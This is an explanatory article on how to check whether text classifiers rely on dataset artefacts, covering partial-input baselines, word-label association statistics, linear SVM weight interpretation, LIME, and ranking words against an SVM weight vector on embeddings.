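# Checking whether a text classifier relies on genuine content or on dataset artefacts: linear weights and feature attribution

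## Dataset artefacts and why test accuracy does not reveal them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Websites use classifiers to filter toxic comments, and researchers use them to sort reviews into positive and negative or to check claims against an encyclopaedia. Almost all classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts, attach the correct label to each, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on examples they kept out of training.

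A classifier can achieve high test accuracy by relying on artefacts, which are regularities that link texts to labels in one dataset only because of how people collected or labelled the data. Examples include a phrase that the annotators favoured or a header that only one source carries. Genuine signal is a feature of the text that reflects the property the task is meant to measure, so it should still help predict the label in new data.

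Researchers have two main ways to look inside a classifier for signs of artefacts. They can read the weights of a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by its weight and adds up the results. For a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, they can use a method such as integrated gradients to divide the output among the input words.

### From text to label to test score

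A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. A simple classifier counts how often each token in its vocabulary occurs. A neural classifier gives each token an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers, and combines these layer by layer into an embedding of the whole text. The classifier uses the counts or the text embedding to calculate a logit for each label, a raw score with no fixed scale. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all labels. A review with a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, of being positive.

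To test a classifier, developers usually split their labelled collection at random, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the rest, the held-out set. This detects a classifier that has only memorised its training texts. But a random split leaves the same artefacts in both parts. If the annotators had a habit, it affects the labels in both, and a classifier that has learned it scores well on both. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates performance only on more text from the same source, labelled by the same process.

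Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans effect" when a model reaches correct answers through an unintended cue. Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century, and he tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people concluded in 1904 that there was no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could, and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as his taps approached the right number. More sums under the original conditions would have seemed to confirm his talent, so Pfungst had to change the conditions to separate the cue from the arithmetic.

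### How artefacts get in

The best-documented source of artefacts is the habits of the people who write the texts. In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) traces some of the workers' habits to a single example in their instructions. The example's premise described two dogs running through a field, the entailed hypothesis included the words "animals outdoors", and the neutral one added a purpose, "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" and "animal" are both among the five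 words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset.

Workers also took shortcuts when writing hypotheses. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity, so it became a marker of contradiction. Deleting words from the premise is a quick way to write an entailed hypothesis, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. Hypothesis length is also related to the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

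Topic imbalance can also create artefacts. The word "cat" signals contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity labels. Six of the ten strongest surface patterns they extracted involved the names of demographic groups.

Formatting can also be an artefact. Ravuru and Srivastava also examined RewardBench2, a benchmark that pairs preferred with rejected answers from language models. In one of its subsets, nine of the ten top features described properties such as length and layout rather than particular words.

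Finally, the procedure that creates the examples can leave clues to the label in the text. The NLI dataset FrameNet Plus contains non-entailed hypotheses made by replacing a word with one that crowd workers had judged a poor paraphrase, which often broke the grammar. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in a sample of sentences its classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. A classifier could do well on such data by checking whether the sentence is grammatical.

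### Classifiers that receive only part of the input

The classifier in that last study received only the hypothesis. An NLI question has no answer without the premise, so any success must come from something other than the relation between the two. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general method, which is to choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it. The model's accuracy is then compared with the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

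Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test hypotheses correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network, and did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried.

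These results changed how researchers interpreted leaderboard scores. One of the stronger SNLI models then available scored 86.5% overall. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether the hypothesis-only fastText classifier had labelled each pair correctly, and the stronger model scored 93.4% on the "easy" part and 72.7% on the "hard" part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The split does not quite establish this, because pairs with unhelpful hypotheses may also be harder for other reasons. The model's score of 72.7% on the hard part, where the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero by construction, also suggests that it made considerable use of the premise.

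Fact verification has the same structure, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The FEVER dataset contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia articles, each labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early and widely used transformer, on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the most common label. Annotators had often produced false claims by negating true ones, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set were in claims labelled "refuted". The figure was 90% in the development set, which is held out from training, so a classifier that relies on this artefact also gains accuracy there.

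To check whether BERT's result could be explained by its knowledge of the world, Schuster and colleagues tested an older network with either embeddings learned from a large body of text or random ones. The network scored 57.3% with the learned embeddings and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its advantage over guessing did not come from knowledge stored in the embeddings.

Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) knew of these findings when they built *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER, and they monitored the association between words and verdicts during annotation. Their claim-only BERT scored 58%, only two points above the majority rate of 56%, although the raw score is close to the 62% on FEVER.

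| Dataset | Input the classifier receives | Accuracy | Majority rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (Gururangan and colleagues) | hypothesis only | 67.0% | 34.3% | 32.7 |
| MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI (Gururangan and colleagues) | hypothesis only | 53.9% | 35.4% | 18.5 |
| FEVER (Schuster and colleagues) | claim only | 61.7% | 33.3% | 28.4 |
| FEVEROUS (Aly and colleagues) | claim only | 58% | 56% | 2 |

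A small gap suggests that the claims contain few artefacts, but the dataset may still have others. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance on it, but a classifier that also sees the premise can score perfectly without doing any inference. Real data can also contain artefacts that a hypothesis-only classifier misses. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised their classifier's accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a person. In FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues found a weak association between the verdict "supported" and evidence that comes first on its Wikipedia page, which a claim-only classifier could not detect because it does not see the evidence.

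A small gap in accuracy between a full-input model and a hypothesis-only model can also have causes other than artefacts. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset on which hypothesis-only models do poorly. In its two later rounds, RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, did little better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone. The study attributed this to the difficulty of the test pairs, not to a flaw in the training data.

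### Counting which words go with which label

A partial-input classifier shows that an artefact exists somewhere in the part it receives. To find out which words carry it, researchers count. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word *w* and a label *l* occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [ p(*w*, *l*) / (p(*w*) p(*l*)) ] = log [ p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ]

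It is zero when the word says nothing about the label and positive when the word makes the label likelier. Its weakness is rare words, because a word that occurs once necessarily occurs with one label every time. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts, which flattens the scores of rare words. Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which multiplies PMI by the joint frequency:

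LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log [ p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ]

The table shows the difference for four words from SNLI, using frequencies that Poliak and colleagues report. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas, using base-2 logarithms and taking each label's share as one third. LMI is shown before dividing by the size of the dataset, which is the same for every word.

| Word | Label | Occurrences | With that label | PMI | LMI × dataset size | *z* |
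|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 108 | 95 | 1.40 | 133 | 12.1 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 | 52 | 1.58 | 82 | 10.2 |
| sleeps | contradiction | 20 | 19 | 1.51 | 29 | 5.9 |
| opposing | entailment | 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 8 | 3.2 |

PMI can rank rare words too highly. It scores "opposing", which occurs only five times, the same as "Nobody" and higher than "sleeping". LMI ranks "sleeping" first, since it could affect the most examples, but it can rank a common phrase too highly when the phrase is only mildly skewed towards a label. In FEVER, for example, LMI ranks "to be" above "unable to" for the label "refuted", although only 50% of the occurrences of "to be" carry that label, compared with 88% for "unable to".

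The last column is a significance test from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). For a word that occurs *n* times, it divides the gap between the observed share *p* and the expected share *p₀* by the standard error: *z* = (*p* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n*). With a strict correction for testing all 28,000 words in SNLI, the threshold is about 5, and "opposing" falls below it. The approximation behind *z* is also poor for a word with only five occurrences. The test also detects frequent words with a slight skew, such as "for" and "to" in neutral hypotheses, which a PMI ranking would miss.

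### Association, reliance and legitimacy

None of these statistics involves a trained model. It is easy to slide from a count table to a verdict on a classifier, and the slide passes over three separate questions:

1. Association: does the word go with the label in the data?
2. Reliance: does the trained model's output change when the word changes and the rest of the text stays fixed?
3. Legitimacy: if the model does rely on the word, is the word a genuine signal or an artefact?

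An association between an artefact and a label does not show that a trained model relies on the artefact. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on full SNLI pairs. They picked test pairs that a simpler or hypothesis-only model had classified correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept the old label. RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%, which fits poorly with their conclusion that such models do not overgeneralise from artefacts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that full-input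 models may still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

The reliance was plainer on FEVER. Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and evidence so that every claim appeared once with supporting and once with refuting evidence, which means the claim alone cannot predict the label. The accuracy of BERT given both claim and evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3% on the new pairs, where chance is 50%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) used a larger release of the same test and found a smaller drop, from 86.9% to 74.8%.

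A model can also rely on a pattern that isn't tied to particular words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models follow a lexical-overlap rule, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples fit the rule and 261 contradict it, so following it usually gives the right answer. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), includes thousands of pairs on which the rule and two narrower versions of it fail, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Four models with high MultiNLI scores mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, where chance is 50%. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped.

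The fault has shrunk since 2019 but has not disappeared. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT with ordinary training scores about 52% on HANS as a whole, including the pairs where the rule works, and RoBERTa scores about 74%. Ravuru and Srivastava also find candidate artefacts automatically and then edit them out of the text. One of these, a negation pattern, multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it.

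Researchers disagree most about which associations between words and labels are legitimate. Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is associated with positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences and would not decide on that word alone. On this view, every association between a single word and a label is spurious, and human data collection will keep producing such associations. Suppose that "amazing" should be equally common under both labels, but annotators discard a fraction *r* of the negative examples that contain it. All the positive examples remain but only 1 − *r* of the negative ones do, so the share of positives among texts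 with "amazing" becomes 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way gives a more precise estimate of this share but does not bring it back to one half.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that requiring every word to be balanced between the labels is both too weak and too strong. If the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word is balanced, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing all combinations of words as well would leave nothing to learn. They add that people need default meanings because most text leaves its context unstated, and that a model without defaults would be worse at language.

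Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes words that the label depends on from words that are only associated with it. In one example, "the pizza was amazing" comes from a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the correct label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The association of "pizza" with positive sentiment is also more likely to break in new data, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than a population that uses "amazing" as an insult. Word counts do not reveal this difference, and Eisenstein's central claim is that identifying it requires knowledge of the task.

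Eisenstein's criterion is more usable for auditing a working classifier. Gardner and colleagues' rule treats every informative word as suspect, so it cannot help an auditor separate artefacts from genuine signals. They acknowledge that "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately, and in a sentiment task, words such as "excellent" are part of what the labels measure. Their argument still applies to how a model uses such words, because a classifier that calls "far from excellent" positive has a fault even though "excellent" is a genuine signal.

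Some cues are hard to classify as artefact or genuine content under either view. In SNLI, the word "animal" is associated with entailment partly because of the example in the annotators' instructions, and partly because a dog is an animal.

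## Reading the word weights of a linear classifier

Unlike PMI and LMI, the weights of a linear classifier come from a trained model. Training fits all the weights together, so each one depends on which other words are in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by weight shows which words move that model's output most. An auditor can check the list for words that have nothing to do with the task.

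### From word counts to a label

A linear support vector machine (SVM) receives a text as a list of numbers *x*, one for each word in the vocabulary. These can be plain counts, but developers often use TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, define it for a word *i* as

*xᵢ* = (frequency of word *i* in the text) × log(*N* / *nᵢ*)

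where *N* is the number of texts and *nᵢ* the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, the second factor is 0 for a word that occurs in all of them, 0.69 for a word in 500 and 4.6 for a word in ten.

The SVM has one weight per word, which together form the weight vector *w*, and it adds an offset *b* to the weighted sum. The label depends only on whether this score is above or below zero:

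label = sign(*w*·*x* + *b*)

Counts and TF-IDF values are never negative, so a word with a positive weight can only push a text towards the positive class. *Viewpoint and Topic Modeling of Current Events* (2016) used this to identify which words pushed a text towards the label "Israeli" and which towards "Palestinian". Geometrically, each word is a dimension, the texts with a score of zero lie on a flat boundary, and the weight vector *w* is perpendicular to it.

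Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*))

where the sum runs over the training texts and *yᵢ* is +1 or −1 depending on the text's label. The part after the Σ is the hinge loss. A positive text with a score of 1.3 adds nothing to it, one with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6, and one on the wrong side at −0.5 adds 1.5. The first term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, which widens the empty margin on both sides of the boundary. The constant *C* sets how much a badly scored text matters compared with large weights. With more than two classes, developers usually train one SVM per class to separate it from all the others.

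### A worked example with six words

An auditor trains the classifier and ranks the words by weight, from most positive to most negative. Words at the top of the list count toward the positive class, and words at the bottom count toward the negative class. The auditor then reads some of the texts that contain odd-looking words to see where those words come from.

Suppose a collection holds ten posts, five from a discussion group on atheism (labelled +1) and five from one on Christianity (labelled −1). The vocabulary has six words, and each word is a feature that equals 1 if the word occurs in the post and 0 otherwise. "Posting" and "host" come from an automatic header, and "Nigel" comes from a contributor who signs his name.

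| Words in the post | Number of posts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| atheist, people, posting, host | 4 | atheism |
| people, posting, host | 1 | atheism |
| church, people | 4 | Christianity |
| nigel, people | 1 | Christianity |

With *C* = 10, the minimum can be worked out by hand. The offset is −0.6 and the weights are in the third column below. The other columns show how the changes discussed later affect the weights.

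| Word | Posts with the word | Weight | Weight × share of its class's posts | Weight if "host" is deleted | Weight with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| posting | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| host | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0 |
| atheist | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| people | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| church | 4 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.67 | 0 |
| nigel | 1 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.67 | 0 |

The classifier labels all ten posts correctly, and it would do the same for new posts of these four kinds. But a Christian post with the header ("church, people, posting, host") scores −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6, so the classifier labels it "atheism". An atheist's post without the header scores −0.6, so the classifier labels it "Christianity".

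The list of weights reveals the header immediately, but it does not reliably show which words are associated with which label. "Atheist" occurs in four posts, all from the atheism group, so it has the same PMI as "posting". But its weight is zero, because the header already gives those four posts a high enough score, and a weight on "atheist" would add to the penalty without reducing the loss. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a weight describes the effect of one feature while all the others stay constant. This is also why a word that is not associated with the label can get a large weight if it cancels noise in another word. Such a word is called a suppressor variable.

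### What distorts the ranking

In the example, "church" and "nigel" have the same weight, although "church" occurs in four posts and "nigel" in one. Adding a hundred more posts that contain "church" and "people" would not change this, because the classifier already scores such posts well enough. Horn and colleagues warn that raw weights can mislead because a word may clearly identify a class yet occur in very few of its texts. They instead multiply the word's weight by its TF-IDF value in each text of the class and add up the results. In the fourth column of the table, which averages these products instead of adding them, "church" is well ahead of "nigel".

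An audit can use both raw and multiplied weights. The multiplied weight shows how much a word contributes to the scores in this collection. The raw weight shows how the word affects a score when it appears, which matters if a name that is rare in the training data is common where the classifier will be used.

A cruder remedy is to drop rare words before training. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* reports a vocabulary of 34,118 words for 2,034 posts from online discussion groups. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a worked example also from scikit-learn, uses the same number of posts but has a vocabulary of 7,831 words. It leaves out common function words and words that occur in fewer than five posts or in more than half of them.

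The units of a feature also affect its weight. The scikit-learn guide on coefficients illustrates this with a linear model that predicts workers' wages. The largest coefficient in magnitude, −0.117, is for not being in a union, while the coefficient for a year of experience is only 0.035. But union membership is 0 or 1, and experience has a standard deviation of about 12 years. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives magnitudes of about 0.045 for union membership and 0.43 for experience, which reverses the order.

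Multiplying each word's weight by the standard deviation of its values works here too, and it lowers the rank of rare words, whose values hardly vary. Doing this after training is safer than dividing each feature by its standard deviation beforehand. That division makes the values of rare words larger, so the penalty shrinks their weights less and they can influence the classifier more.

An L2 penalty makes words that occur together share their weight, because it adds up the squares of the weights. Two weights of 0.8 give a penalty of 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, while a single weight of 1.6 would give 2.56. The classifier therefore splits the header's influence evenly between "posting" and "host", and deleting "host" from the vocabulary raises the weight of "posting" from 0.80 to 1.33. If the header had twenty words, each would have a weight of only about 0.1, but the weights would total almost 2.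 An auditor who finds one word of a header or signature should look up the others and add their weights.

An L1 penalty adds up absolute values instead of squares. It is the same for weights of 0.8 and 0.8 as for 1.6 and 0, and it often sets weights to exactly zero. In the example, the lowest-penalty solution puts a total weight of 2 on the header words and zero on every other word. The split between "posting" and "host" is arbitrary, and the table shows one possibility. A short list of nonzero L1 weights is easy to read, but a word missing from it may still be informative.

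Retraining the classifier on different samples of the data shows which weights are stable. Refitting without Nigel's post removes the weight on "nigel" and moves "church" from −0.40 to −0.67. In the guide's wage model, age and experience rise together, and across refits on 25 overlapping samples, whenever one of their coefficients is positive, the other is negative. Removing age makes the coefficient of experience much more stable.

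In *Learning About Meetings*, Kim and Rudin (2013) trained a linear SVM on the wording of 2,324 suggestions made in design meetings to predict whether the other participants accepted them. Over five refits, the weight of "energy" averaged 0.0024 with a standard deviation of 0.0032, so even its sign is uncertain. When they kept only the 244 words whose frequency differed most clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions, according to a significance test suited to small counts, accuracy rose from 83% to 87.2%.

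That improvement is weak evidence for filtering. The participants accepted 2,115 of the 2,324 suggestions, so always guessing "accepted" would have scored 91%. The test also used counts from all the suggestions, including those on which Kim and Rudin later measured accuracy. Horn and colleagues consider the weights of an inaccurate classifier meaningless, and comparing accuracy with the majority rate is a quick way to check whether a word list is worth reading.

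### Header words in the 20 Newsgroups data

The best-known case of an artefact in a list of words comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from twenty online discussion groups. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained an SVM to separate the posts on atheism from those on Christianity, and it scored 94.0% on held-out posts. Its radial basis function kernel allows a curved boundary, so unlike a linear classifier it had no single weight for each word. To find the influential words, they introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME deletes random words from one text, records the classifier's output for each shortened version, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily.

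For one post, the words with the largest weights in that small model included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all from the header. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. The classifier scored 57.3% on them, where guessing would score 50%. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the suspect features by hand, did worse on held-out posts and better on the web pages:

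| Training data | Held-out posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| posts with suspect features removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many other ways, so artefacts may not explain all of the remaining gap between 88.6% and 69.0%.

The same header affects other kinds of model. *LIME*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that scored 92.4% on the same two groups. Removing "Host" and "NNTP" from one post lowered the forest's predicted probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31.

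scikit-learn's worked example repeats the check with a classifier that really is linear, on four of the newsgroups, and multiplies each weight by the word's average TF-IDF value. The top five words for atheism are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Two of them come from the email address of one frequent contributor, Keith Schneider at Caltech, which other people's software copied into their replies. After the example strips out headers, signatures and quoted text, the top five are "don" (a fragment of "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post". The name has gone and accuracy is lower, but most of the new words say little about atheism either.

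Removing the headers does not remove everything that identifies the writers. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, deleted the headers before training a linear SVM on all twenty groups, but the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" still appeared among its twenty top words for the group on space. "Henry" occurs 201 times in the training posts, 79.1% of them in that group, and "nicho" occurs in nine posts, all about space. For the group on medicine, "she" ranked twentieth among the top words.

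The result for "she" depends partly on how Arras and colleagues made the list. They multiplied each word's weight by its TF-IDF value and ranked words by their highest product in any single test post, and one post on medicine contains "she" 18 times. Raw weights could give a different order. Arras and colleagues found that, for the same SVM, this product and the squared weight alone picked the same top word in only 50.9% of posts.

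As Eisenstein argued, deciding which words on a list are artefacts takes knowledge of the task. Werwath (2018), in *Automatic Coding for Neonatal Jaundice From Free Text Data Using Ensemble Methods*, inspected an SVM that classifies hospital notes by whether the newborn had jaundice. Its top words included "bili", short for bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, and "phototherapy", the usual treatment. Werwath concluded that the classifier uses relevant words, which is reasonable for assigning a diagnosis code after the hospital stay. If the aim were to predict jaundice before doctors had noticed it, "phototherapy" would be an artefact, because it appears in the notes only after doctors have noticed the jaundice.

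For long lists, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) automates part of this judgement. It trains a second classifier to estimate how likely each top word is to be spurious, and removes the most likely ones first.

### What the weights imply about a transformer

Werwath read the words from the SVM but recommended a different classifier, an ensemble of decision trees that was more accurate (90.9% against 86.5%). Using a linear model in the same way to interpret a transformer, which has no list of word weights, assumes that two models trained on the same texts rely on the same words.

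Arras and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a neural network that combines the embeddings of neighbouring words. Its best version scored 80.19%, against the SVM's 80.10%, but its top words were nearly all related to the subject of the group, and "she" was not among those for medicine. Some of its top words never occurred in the training data. The network could use them because their embeddings resemble those of words that did, while the SVM has no weight for a word outside its vocabulary.

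Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, measured the overlap directly. They trained several models on the same data, including 12,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and took each model's ten most important words in each review. For the SVM, these were the words with the largest weights. For XGBoost, another ensemble of decision trees, they used how much each word had reduced the training error. For BERT and an LSTM, an older neural network that processes a text word by word, they used attention, the numbers that set how much each token contributes at a given step. To compare two lists, they divided the number of shared words by the number of different words across both lists. The last column converts this similarity into an approximate number of shared words.

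| Models compared on Yelp | Average similarity | Shared words out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with L2 and SVM with L1 | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 0.14 | 2.5 |

The SVM and XGBoost share more important words with each other than either shares with a neural network. The LSTM's important words are closer to the SVM's than to BERT's, even though the LSTM and BERT are both neural networks. Agreement on the label does not increase the overlap much. On some of the data, the SVM and the LSTM shared fewer important words when they gave the same label than when they gave different ones.

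Part of the disagreement comes from comparing weights with attention, because researchers dispute whether attention measures importance. In one review of a burrito restaurant, BERT's top ten words include a full stop, "me" and "i", and only "quick" is also on the SVM's list. When Lai and colleagues applied LIME to both models instead, the two lists shared "and", "fresh" and "favorite". Across the three datasets, LIME generally raised the similarity between models, but the SVM and XGBoost still agreed with each other more than with the neural networks.

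The weights of a linear model therefore show which artefacts are available in the data, not which ones a transformer trained on the same data uses. If "posting" alone is enough to separate two newsgroups, any model trained on those posts could use it, so it is worth testing. A transformer may not use it, just as BERT and RoBERTa did not use the negation pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava found. A transformer may also rely on an artefact that a classifier with one weight per word cannot represent, such as the lexical-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues identified.

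## Ranking words by similarity to the weight vector of an SVM on embeddings

A linear SVM can take a text embedding as its input instead of word counts. An encoder, usually a pretrained transformer, turns each text into a few hundred numbers, and the SVM learns one weight for each number. A large weight on the 212th number means that this number affects the predicted label, but it doesn't show which words make the number large.

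An auditor can work around this by embedding single words with the same encoder. Each word's embedding has as many dimensions as the weight vector, so the auditor can measure how far each word lies in the direction of the weights. Ranking a whole vocabulary this way gives a list much like the one from a classifier that counts words.

### The procedure

1. Embed every training text and train a linear SVM on the embeddings. Check that its held-out accuracy is well above the majority rate.
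2. If the embeddings went through any rescaling or compression before training, convert the weights back to the encoder's original coordinates.
3. Collect a vocabulary, for example every word that occurs in at least five training texts, and embed each word with the same encoder.
4. For each word, calculate the dot product *w*·*e*(word) or the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors.
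5. Sort the words and read perhaps fifty from each end of the list.
6. Look up the odd-looking words in the training texts and count how often they occur with each label.

Ranking words by their similarity to an SVM's weight vector is a working practice, not an established method with a standard paper. Related published methods differ from it in important ways. Yerebakan, Bhatia and Shinagawa (2020), in *Supervised Understanding of Word Embeddings*, trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of words, not texts. They started with a few keywords on a topic and some random words, then sorted a vocabulary of 250,000 words by the classifier's score. With the keywords "smoking", "smoker" and "tobacco", the high-scoring words included "cigarettes" and "smoke". They used logistic regression but said any linear model would work. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through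 max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) used an SVM's direction and a cosine search, but it too separated groups of words, not texts.

*Say My Name* (2024) is closer in purpose, although it audits image classifiers. It ranks keywords by their cosine similarity to an embedding of what the classifier has learned about a class, then removes the keywords that describe the intended class. Keywords that still rank high may point to a bias. The same filter helps with text: in an audit of a toxicity classifier, removing the insults makes it easier to notice a place name or a piece of formatting among the top-ranked words.

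### When the word scores are exact

Static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. The simplest way to embed a text is to average the vectors of its words, as *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) did before training an SVM on 6,558 film reviews. For a text with the tokens *t₁* to *tₙ*, the embedding is

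*x* = (1/*n*) Σ *e*(*tⱼ*)

and the SVM's score is

*w*·*x* + *b* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*e*(*tⱼ*) + *b*

The score is therefore the average of the words' dot products, plus the offset. In a text of 20 words, replacing a word whose dot product is 6 with one whose dot product is 2 lowers the score by exactly (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2. For this kind of classifier, the ranked list is as trustworthy as a list of word weights.

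The offset *b* affects how to read the middle of the list. A one-word text scores *w*·*e* + *b*, so a word is neutral when its dot product is −*b*, not zero. If *b* is −3, a word with a dot product of 2 counts towards the negative class.

Ranking by cosine can change the order. Suppose the weight vector is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the vocabulary has two words:

| Word vector | Length | Dot product with *w* | Cosine with *w* |
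|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| (4, 1) | 4.12 | 16 | 0.78 |

The first word points in the same direction as the weights, so it has the highest possible cosine, but the second word moves the score more because its vector is much longer. A text containing both has the embedding (2.3, 0.9) and scores 10.5 before the offset, the average of the two words' scores, 5 and 16. The dot product is the right measure of contribution. Ranking by cosine is useful as a second list when a few very long vectors fill the top of the dot-product list.

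Many sentence encoders rescale every output to a length of 1, so the dot product and the cosine rank words in the same order, but that order may be wrong. The encoder averages the word vectors at their original lengths and then rescales the average. The second word therefore still dominates the two-word text, even though it ranks below the first when each is encoded alone.

Even exact word scores are not independent of each other. A classifier with a separate weight for each of 30,000 words has 30,000 weights, but an SVM on 300-dimensional embeddings uses the same 300 weights to score every word, so words with similar vectors must get similar scores. *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For GloVe-like Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the same effect in clusters of texts, where a word's contribution also depends on similar words in those texts.

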